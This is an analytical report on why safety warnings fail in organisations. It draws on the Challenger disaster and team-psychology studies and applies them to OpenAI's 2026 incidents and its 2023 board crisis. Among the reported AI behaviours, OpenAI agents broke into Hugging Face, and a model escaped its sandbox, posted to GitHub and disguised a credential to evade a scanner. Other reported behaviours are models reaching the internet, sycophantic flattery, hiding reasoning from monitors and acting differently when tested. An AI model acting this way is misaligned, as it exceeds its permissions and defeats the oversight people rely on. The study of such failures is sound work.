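Some warnings reach the right people and still fail. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She used official documents, testimony and interviews to reconstruct what NASA and its contractor had known at each stage about the rubber seals in the booster rockets. One of her explanations was structural secrecy, the way an organisation's division of labour, reporting rules and volume of paperwork can keep people from understanding information that nobody is hiding.

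The engineers responsible for the seals had recorded damage on earlier flights and discussed it in formal reviews before launches. The reviews had four levels, and the presentations became shorter at higher levels. Officials near the top were responsible for the whole shuttle, so the seals were one item among many. They relied on the specialists' conclusion that the risk was acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers objected that the weather was too cold for the seals, but the officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection. In Vaughan's reading, the managers who settled the matter at their own level broke no reporting rule.

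Popular accounts often treat *Challenger* as a case of the mum effect. The Decision Lab reports that the physicist Richard Feynman found NASA engineers put the chance of an engine failure between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. It suggests that each level made the estimate a little more favourable before passing it up. The figures alone don't show this, because the same gap could have arisen if managers had never received the engineers' estimate or had calculated their own in another way.

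Structural secrecy applies well to AI development because a safety violation can look different to each specialist. A researcher may record a fault in a training run while a security analyst sees a valid credential in normal use. Only someone with both pieces of information, and some idea of the model's goal, would recognise that it had got past a limit. Being willing to speak up would not help the researcher or the analyst, because neither would know there was a violation to report. OpenAI's alert of 27 June may be an example of this.

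Vaughan studied one disaster in depth, knowing how it ended. Her work shows that an organisation can lose a warning in this way without anyone concealing it, but she does not estimate how often that happens.

### Why teams in the same company differ

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or asking for help, without being humiliated or punished. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, measured it at an American office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, asking, for example, whether colleagues held mistakes against them. She also asked managers who received each team's work to rate the team, and she observed and interviewed some teams.

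Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in "learning behaviour", which included discussing errors and seeking feedback. But team members rated both things themselves, and a cheerful team might score itself highly on each. When outside managers rated the learning behaviour, the share fell to 35%, which is still substantial, although these managers barely distinguished teams that learned from teams that performed well. A team's confidence in its own abilities was a weaker predictor of learning behaviour in both sets of ratings. Supportive resources and coaching by team leaders were associated with higher psychological safety.

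Edmondson measured everything at about the same time, so she could not establish what caused what. Teams may feel safer because they have discussed errors successfully. But members of the same team tended to agree about how safe they felt, while teams under the same management differed. Her earlier study found the same differences between nursing teams in one hospital. A nurse on one team said that the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another said of mistakes, "You get put on trial!"

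A company-wide reporting policy can work in one team and fail in another. Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because a team that reports few violations may have models that commit few or staff who are afraid to report them.

Her study measured openness within teams, not whether teams report problems to people above them. Members of a close, trusting research team might discuss a violation frankly, fix it together and see no reason to tell anyone else.

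### When the employee wants a milder response

In the mechanisms so far, people are afraid, uncomfortable or short of information. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a warning can lose most of its detail without any of that. A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects both. If they want somewhat different actions, the sender's exact knowledge cannot survive the exchange. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in part of the proof, but confirmed the theorem it supports.)

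Suppose an employee sees exactly how severe an incident is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The manager wants a response that matches the severity, where 0 means carrying on and 1 means stopping everything. The employee, who has a deadline, prefers a response that is lower by an amount *b*. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted. The employee can claim any severity without penalty, and the manager cannot check the claim.

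Let *b* be 0.1. If the manager took reports at face value, an employee who saw a severity of 0.7 would report 0.6. A manager who expected this would add 0.1 back, so the employee would report a lower figure still. Exact numbers become worthless. What can survive is a choice between broad categories, such as "minor" and "serious", provided the employee has no reason to pick the wrong one. The boundary between them, *t*, follows in four steps:

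1. A manager who hears "minor" knows only that the severity lies between 0 and *t*, and chooses the middle of that range, *t*/2.
2. A manager who hears "serious" knows that it lies between *t* and 1, and chooses (1 + *t*)/2.
3. At exactly *t*, the employee must find both responses equally good, or the boundary would move. The employee's preferred response, *t* − *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them, at *t*/2 + 1/4.
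4. Setting *t* − *b* equal to *t*/2 + 1/4 gives *t* = 1/2 + 2*b*. With *b* at 0.1, the boundary is 0.7.

The manager's two responses are then 0.35 and 0.85. An incident of severity 0.69 counts as "minor" and gets a response of 0.35, about half of what the manager would have chosen knowing the exact severity.

A third category does not fit. By the same reasoning, each category must be wider than the one above it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Three categories would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. When *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches 1 and no incident is severe enough to count as "serious". The manager then learns nothing from any report and responds to all of them with 0.5.

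These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured *b* in an AI company. The model also covers the reverse case, in which a safety researcher wants a stronger response than the manager does, by the same 0.1. The boundary is then at 0.3, and the researcher reports everything above it as "serious", so the manager cannot distinguish a moderate problem from an emergency. Managers who complain that the safety team always raises the alarm may be describing this accurately, even when the emergency is real.

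Telling staff to be more candid has no effect in this model, because it doesn't change the employee's incentive. Evidence the manager can check does help, because a log of what the agent did is harder to slant than a severity rating. Setting the response in advance also helps. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a mild description less likely to weaken the response, although the responders still judge what counts as a false alert.

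### What a chain of people loses

A warning usually has to pass through several people. Suppose four people stand between the first observer and someone with the right to stop the system, and each passes the warning on with a probability of 0.8. Although each person looks fairly reliable, the probability that the warning gets through all four is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

If the company adds a second channel, such as a direct line to a safety team, that works half the time and independently of the first, a warning is lost only when both fail. The main chain fails 59% of the time, and the second channel fails in half of those cases, so about 30% of warnings are lost and 70% get through. A mediocre second channel helps more than a considerable improvement to the first, because all four people in the main chain would have to be almost 92% reliable to match it.

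The second channel helps only when it delivers a warning that the main chain has lost. If one manager controls both and stops a warning in the second for the same reason as in the first, this never happens, and delivery stays at 41%. If the manager is only the last of the four links, and the second channel also ends with that manager, it can still deliver warnings that the first three people lost, which raises delivery to about 60%. In that case, delivery can't exceed 80%, the share of warnings the manager passes on, however good the second channel becomes.

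In a real reporting chain, the links are rarely independent. People who hear that a colleague ignored an alert may ignore it too, and a shared belief that speaking up is futile would make everyone in the chain less likely to pass a warning on. The calculation also counts a warning as either delivered or lost, but Rosen and Tesser's subjects passed on only part of the message.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

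The same silence at the top can have any of these causes, but each leaves different records lower down.

| Mechanism | What it predicts that the others do not | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Mum effect | One person describes the same event frankly to bystanders and vaguely to the person it affects | Messages to peers and to the project head, side by side |
| Employee silence | Many people know, and none of them sends a report | Private chats, interviews, notes from people who left |
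| Structural secrecy | The report arrives complete and the recipients see nothing unusual in it | Delivery records, and the questions recipients asked |
| Low psychological safety | Reporting differs between teams under the same rules, and changes with the team leader | Reports by team, compared with what monitors recorded |
| Different preferred responses | Severity ratings bunch just below the level that triggers a costly response | The ratings, compared with a later independent review |

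These causes also need different remedies. An anonymous reporting line may help with silence, but it does nothing for a specialist who saw no problem to report. Joint reviews by research and security staff address structural secrecy, but they require a frightened employee to speak in front of more people. If a company treats all of these causes as poor communication and responds with training in speaking up, it will address only some of them.

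OpenAI's published account does not show which of the explanations in the table applies to its own case. Responders gave advice on the 27 June alert, so complete silence is unlikely to explain what happened there, but any of the explanations could fit the late May sighting.

### From laboratories and NASA to AI companies

The laboratory experiments isolate a cause, but their subjects were mostly students with no job to lose, and the classic experiment concerned a stranger's phone call. They are good evidence that people withhold bad news even when they have little to fear, but are little help in estimating how much a well-paid engineer withholds from a vice-president.

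The software studies are the closest match to AI companies, which also run technical projects with deadlines and executive sponsors. But the bad news in those studies was usually about lateness or defects, for which the person reporting it might be blamed. A model's escape from its sandbox may be nobody's fault, and may even count as good news because it shows the model's skill. Staff who would hide a missed deadline might eagerly share an impressive escape. News of the escape would then spread quickly, but the danger would be left out, which is closer to structural secrecy than to the mum effect.

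NASA had formal reviews, outside contractors and months between flights. An AI developer can start a new run within days, and its staff may share chat channels that cut across the hierarchy. Those channels should mean fewer warnings are lost because of the distance between the sender and the people who need to hear them, but they also give each person more to read.

The largest difference is that software now makes many of the first observations. The mum effect and employee silence arise when people protect their careers, so they cannot weaken an alert until a person receives it. Structural secrecy can weaken it earlier, because the software's summary of an agent's activity for the person on call may omit the detail that a specialist would have recognised, much as NASA's shorter presentations did.

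No published study appears to have measured psychological safety inside a leading AI developer, or tracked warnings there from one level of the company to the next. The records for such a study may already exist, because a monitor logs violations whether or not anybody reports them. Those logs give researchers a count of violations that Edmondson and Milliken lacked. An outside assessor with access to the logs could compare them with what each team escalated.

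## Why leaders who were warned went ahead, and when they stopped

A leader can receive a warning intact and still decide to carry on. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September 2026, the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

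### What leaders had been told

The evidence for this exchange is uneven. Reporters saw messages containing the employees' warning, but don't make clear whether they also saw the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The newspaper does not date the e-mails or name the executives who answered. It also reports that staff had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that two employees said the company dismissed such questions or acted too slowly.

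OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the published reply, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with executives. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

If the exchange happened as described, the executives did not make the decision out of ignorance. They received the warning and apparently understood it, since their reported answer was about the schedule and did not dispute the monitoring gap. But the employees had warned of a general weakness, not of a model that had got past a limit. OpenAI later confirmed a gap of this kind when it said its chain-of-thought monitors had not run on the July evaluations.

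A Reuters story from November, carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), describes complaints made over a much longer period. Five unnamed people said that staff began raising security concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. That is the employees' interpretation, and Reuters cites no document that confirms it.

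Most of these complaints concerned outsiders who might steal OpenAI's technology. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed the following year, wrote a memo about Chinese infiltration and shared it with some directors. One complaint is closer to the events of 2026. Three people said in the full story, which NDTV also carried, that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes. The three were worried about attackers, but an untested change to a sandbox can also let a model escape.

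OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work under strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the unnamed sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If so, OpenAI had enough engineers to do more of this work earlier but had assigned them to other things.

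### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI overrode a warning from some expert testers and released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, an excessive eagerness to please the user, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

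OpenAI chose the measurements over the testers' impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and started a full rollback on Monday. The company now says the launch was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a particularly poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials judge models by the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial because of that fault. The testers' judgement did not depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight than it got.

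OpenAI promised to treat such impressions as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the measurements look good. Its review does not name the person who made the decision. The case also differs from the July breach because OpenAI could withdraw the update in about a day, while nobody can undo a break-in at another company.

### Deadlines and rivals

The executives' reported answer to the e-mails gives the simplest reason for going ahead. Missing a release date does definite harm, and somebody has to answer for it, whereas a breach may never happen. Competition makes delay more damaging. Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

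Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that developers increasingly agreed on the possible need for a slowdown, but that none could slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer a general slowdown to none, but each does better by continuing, because it can take the lead if its rivals slow down and keep pace if they don't. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international solution, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The US government also added to the pressure to continue. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says "We can't pause", because China would not.

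Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about the risks of AI, doesn't accept competition as an excuse. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that the companies had spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had instead pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

Rivalry is a plausible reason for refusing a months-long pause in training, but a weaker reason for running a test without monitors the company already has, because adding them should take far less time.

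### Ambiguous evidence

Leaders seldom receive proof that a system is dangerous. Many alerts are false, and a company that stopped for all of them would get little done. When the evidence is unclear, the decision often depends on whether the default is to continue a run until somebody shows that it is dangerous or to stop it until somebody shows that it is safe.

Engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch told the presidential commission that the burden of proof had shifted the night before. They were used to proving that a launch was safe, but now felt that managers wanted proof that it was unsafe, and they had too little data on cold weather to provide it. GPT-4o's testers were in a similar position, with a suspicion they could not yet support with measurements. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been too on 27 June, when they advised that a suspicious run need not stop.

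### Breaches that become routine

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a repeated breach of a rule because nothing bad has followed. Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. Under NASA's design for the booster rockets, hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they investigated, concluded that the seals had enough margin and cleared the next flight. After that, they treated similar damage as acceptable. When they found worse damage, they analysed that too and widened the acceptable range. Each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one, and nobody had to approve the whole change at once.

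AI developers could reach the same point by patching one sandbox after another. The anonymous employee's remark to TIME about earlier escapes suggests such a routine but can't establish it. Severity ratings from several years would be better evidence. If staff rated similar escapes as less and less serious even as the models became more skilled, they had probably grown used to them.

The comparison with NASA's rocket seals understates one danger, because each new AI model may be better at escaping than the last. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that previous models stopped at the limits of a sandbox, while a newer, more persistent one often kept looking for a way around them. A record of harmless escapes by older models is therefore weak evidence that the next model's escapes will be harmless.

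### Near misses read as proof of safety

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in 2008 on how people interpret near misses. In one, participants judged the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success, and lower after a failure. In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm was likely. Those who knew that earlier drives through storms had ended without damage were more willing to take the risk.

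The choices were hypothetical, but a calculation shows why the reasoning is dangerous. Suppose a manager thinks a model's escape has either a 5% or a 20% chance of doing serious harm and considers the two equally likely, so the average risk is 12.5%. Three escapes then cause no harm.

- If the true risk is 5%, three harmless escapes in a row have a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%.
- If it is 20%, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

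Three harmless escapes are weak evidence of which risk is the true one, because the manager would often see them in either case. The manager should now give the lower risk a weight of 86 / (86 + 51), or about 63%, which lowers the average only to about 10.6%. But if three escapes are more than the manager expected, the total danger may be higher than the original estimate.

### Costs that fall on others

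A leader who estimates the danger correctly may still go ahead if other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose stopping a run would cost a company $20m, and continuing it carries a 5% chance that its agents break into outside systems and do $1bn of harm. The company would bear 30% of that harm through compensation and lost business, and outsiders would bear the rest. The company's expected loss from continuing is $15m, which is less than the cost of stopping, even though the total expected harm is $50m.

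The company's expected loss from continuing is 0.05 × 0.30 × $1bn, or $15m. That is less than the $20m it would cost to stop, so the company continues. But the total expected harm is 0.05 × $1bn, or $50m, which is two and a half times the cost of stopping.

Stopping a run costs $20m, so it is worth stopping when the expected loss from going ahead is higher than that. The company counts only its own loss of $300m, so it stops when the probability of that loss is above 6.7% ($20m divided by $300m). Someone who counts everybody's losses, which total $1bn, would stop above 2%. When the probability is between 2% and 6.7%, the company goes ahead with runs that should stop.

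Changing the numbers shows how the other reasons affect the decision. At a 5% risk, the company would stop if it had to bear more than 40% of the harm. It would also stop if an agreement with rivals halved the cost of stopping to $10m, because any risk above 3.3% would then justify stopping. But even full liability would not stop the company if its managers had wrongly concluded from a series of near misses that the risk was only 1%, because they would expect to lose $10m by going ahead and $20m by stopping.

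The company could also pause briefly to investigate. Suppose this costs $1m and reveals half of the cases in which a breach would follow, with no false alarms. The expected cost is then $9m: $1m for the pause, $0.5m for runs the company stops as a result (2.5% of $20m) and $7.5m for breaches it still fails to foresee (2.5% of $300m). Carrying on without investigating has an expected cost of $15m, so even a company that ignored everyone else's losses would choose to investigate. Leaders may refuse an expensive stop because some of the harm would fall on outsiders, but this doesn't explain refusing a cheap investigation. Leaders who refused one must also have underestimated the risk or given too much weight to the deadline.

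The example assumes that stopping removes the danger and that the delay doesn't harm outsiders. If customers also lose by waiting, the 2% threshold should be higher. The incentives can be more lopsided inside the company, because an executive responsible for a release date feels most of the consequences of missing it and may feel little of the harm to strangers.

### When the companies stopped

OpenAI's leaders had stopped a system at least once before the Hugging Face breach. The company described the episode on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the breach. Employees had been trying out a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model was supposed to post the results of one experiment only on an internal channel, but it escaped its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another task, it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner.

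OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session, since steps that look harmless individually can add up to a violation. It then restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared, so the pause must have come before the breach of 11 July.

OpenAI presents the episode as a success for cautious, monitored use. The pause was a real response to a near miss, but its effect was narrow. When the new monitor interrupts a session, the employee using the model decides whether to continue, and that employee presumably wants the task finished. OpenAI had also learned that a persistent model could escape a sandbox, yet in July it ran persistent models in hacking tests without its chain-of-thought monitors.

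The larger stops came after the breach. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules and slowed Astra's development, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

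On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training for the latest models it intended to release. The company cited the breach and the early results on Astra as reasons, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of Astra's other workloads were also waiting for more secure environments.

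Anthropic took a different public position that month. It said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but it did pause some of its higher-risk training environments. Fortune (2026) reported that, partly because of employees' growing concerns, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models in hacking tests. Both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. Anthropic's statement is compatible with its partial pause, because a company can close some environments and keep training the model in others.

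OpenAI's new readiness to stop was tested in September, when a model reached the internet through a network error. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a responder saw the alert promptly, but the automatic stop failed, staff were confused about whether the run should end, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should have paused it much sooner. When the company checked its records, it found other unauthorised internet access that it had missed. It paused training of its most advanced models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, The Insider reported.

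Also in late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been expected to release in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and keeping the model within the limits of its tasks. The New York Times attributed the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. This time researchers' objections kept OpenAI from going ahead with a planned release, which the two employees' objections had reportedly failed to do months earlier.

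### What was different when OpenAI stopped

The table compares OpenAI's decisions to stop by what prompted them and whether the public already knew of any harm.

| Decision (2026) | What prompted it | Was harm already public? | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, before the July breach | Violations during internal use | No; only the GitHub post was visible | Staff access to one model |
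| Astra, 7 August | Early tests of its hacking ability | None by Astra, but the Hugging Face breach was | Activities below the new security standard |
| Training pause, disclosed 18 August | The breach and the tests of Astra | Yes | Two weeks of training; the largest planned run |
| Training pause, September | A model's access to the internet | The July breach was | Training of the most advanced models |
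| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Internal tests and researchers' concerns | None by this model, but the July breach was | The October release |

OpenAI paused the long-horizon model without waiting for public harm, but that pause affected only a limited internal trial with no customers waiting. The stops that put major training runs or a release at risk all came after the Hugging Face incident became public. In the invented example, publicity would make a company stop sooner because customers and regulators would be less forgiving, so the company would expect to bear more of the damage from the next breach. Publicity would also make a low estimate of the risk harder to defend.

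During the same weeks, the models also became more capable, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies publicly called for a means of slowing down. Astra's results also triggered a written rule, so nobody had to persuade others that the danger justified a delay. The timing alone cannot separate the effects of these factors from the effect of publicity. If OpenAI had made an expensive stop on internal evidence before July, that would show that publicity was unnecessary, but the company's accounts of its pauses do not describe one.

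These cases are also a biased sample. A company has much more reason to announce that it paused than that it overruled a warning. The employees' e-mails became public only because reporters saw them. OpenAI's leaders may have stopped other runs quietly, or ignored other warnings that nobody leaked.

### The dispute between staff and management

By November, the disagreement had spread from particular tests to whether to train stronger models at all. On November 24, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios cited more than two dozen sources but did not name the employees who feared that leaders would put profit first. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that some employees thought the problems could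 be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

They were partly concerned that leaders might be relying on misleading evidence. Axios' sources said some models hid their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Researchers also said models could recognise a test and behave differently, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). If they are right, good test results may be no more reassuring than GPT-4o's user ratings.

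Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reports that several employees also felt executives had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement, because the employees are unnamed and it concerns their leaders' state of mind. They can't easily check the danger itself either, because the companies do not publish the details of unreleased models.

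OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". For example, it said it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company directly addressed the charge about profit in its answer, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had addressed it after the company's stock market debut. He said that Anthropic would not speed up training and release until it was confident enough of its models' safety, and promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians.

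According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that the largest developers agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees. A shared limit would rely less on each company's restraint and reduce what any one company lost by stopping, but the industry has not reached a binding agreement.

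## What boards were told

A board can dismiss the chief executive or stop a project, but most directors work part-time and never see a model's logs. They learn of a safety violation only if somebody tells them. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and their main source of information, because they no longer trusted what he said. Several people involved have since testified about what the board was told and by whom.

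### How a board learns anything

A board gets most of its information from management. The chief executive and senior staff write the papers, propose the agenda and answer questions. A committee of directors can study one subject more closely, but the same managers usually brief it. Auditors check some of a company's claims independently, but financial auditors examine accounts, not the behaviour of models. OpenAI announced its first four embedded outside assessors only in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A director may also hear directly from an employee, but that depends on the employee's courage and often on chance.

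Managers know what happened and have staff to write it up, so boards usually hear their version first. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, reinforces this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Directors may also inspect the company's records, but they need to know what to look for. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, described the chief executive as a board's "main source of information about the company". In remarks quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, she said a board could not do its job if it distrusted him.

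Contacting a director directly is an unreliable way to inform a board, as the outside tester Labenz found in 2022. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* describes an early version of GPT-4 that suggested assassinating named AI leaders when he posed as an anti-AI radical. A later version, which OpenAI expected to refuse dangerous requests, still failed a basic test. Labenz told a director about his worries, and the director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. Labenz says the company then told the director that Labenz had been indiscreet, and removed him from the testing programme. He still told OpenAI that he supported the launch. This is only Labenz's account, but if it is accurate, the director tried to check an outside warning and got the answer from management.

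### ChatGPT and the disputed approvals

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had not known in advance, and that she and other directors learned of the release on Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). By "the board" she must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were directors too.

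Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal, answered her in *The Economist* that month. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Both accounts can be true. Management may have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board, since few people expected it to attract so much attention. In that case, the outside directors depended on management's guess about what would matter.

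In the same interview, Toner made the more serious allegation that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *The Optimist* (2025), by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to approve certain releases, had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

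If Hagey's account is right, the board received a false statement about a safety control. Altman may not have known it was false, because an executive can mistake a pending request for an approval. Emails showing what he had read before the meeting would help distinguish an error from a lie. Toner's request was important because a director who accepted the oral report would have believed that the control was working.

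### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed reliable safety procedures before its technology became more powerful.

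Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had made the same allegation in an August 2024 letter to Californian policymakers. According to Portfolio, they wrote that the deployment broke internal safety procedures. Microsoft first told *The New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. It later corrected this and said that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Because Microsoft confirmed it, the missed review is one of the better-supported facts in the dispute.

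How OpenAI's directors found out is less certain. Hagey writes that one of the outside directors learned of the missed review from an employee who stopped them in a corridor after a board meeting of about six hours. Nobody had mentioned the review at the meeting. Management may not yet have known about it, since Microsoft ran the test, or may have thought it too small to raise. Hagey's account does not establish that anyone deliberately concealed it.

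The test still damaged trust, and *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who was on the board, testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. A nonprofit board was supposed to restrain a profit-seeking business, which it could not do without accurate information.

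McCauley also testified about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. She said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had told him the model did not need a safety board review. In Hagey's account, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, checked with the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who did not know where Altman had got that impression. Some coverage of the trial merges this episode with the test in India, but OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, about a year after that test.

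### The memos and Altman's dismissal

By the autumn of 2023, senior executives were giving the outside directors evidence that had not come through Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that Murati and Sutskever had both questioned his suitability to lead. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the outside directors, and a separate one about Brockman. He accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

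Sutskever sent the memo to Toner, McCauley and the third outside director, Adam D'Angelo, in a form designed to disappear. He testified that he had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions go away. Although Sutskever was a very senior employee and sat on the board himself, he had waited to report directly to the outside directors until he thought a majority might support him.

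Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on Murati for some of the memo's claims without checking them with the people concerned. He also said that the board had rushed the process, partly because its members were inexperienced. The directors had got around management's control of information, but they had no reliable way to check what they received.

On 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Sutskever joined them in calling for Altman's return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI reinstated him five days after the dismissal, under pressure from staff, investors and Microsoft. Toner and McCauley left the board.

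During those days the company's lawyers also pressed the directors about their legal duties. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported Toner's claim that one lawyer tried to intimidate her by warning that the directors could be in breach of their duties if the company fell apart. Toner disagreed because OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to its mission, which did not always mean preserving the business.

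Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever at the 2026 trial to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk himself had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Courthouse News reported that jurors had already watched a video deposition in which Toner said the company gave safety less priority as its for-profit side developed. Musk's side presented these witnesses to help prove that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, rather than to give a full history of the board. In cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

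### What WilmerHale concluded

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

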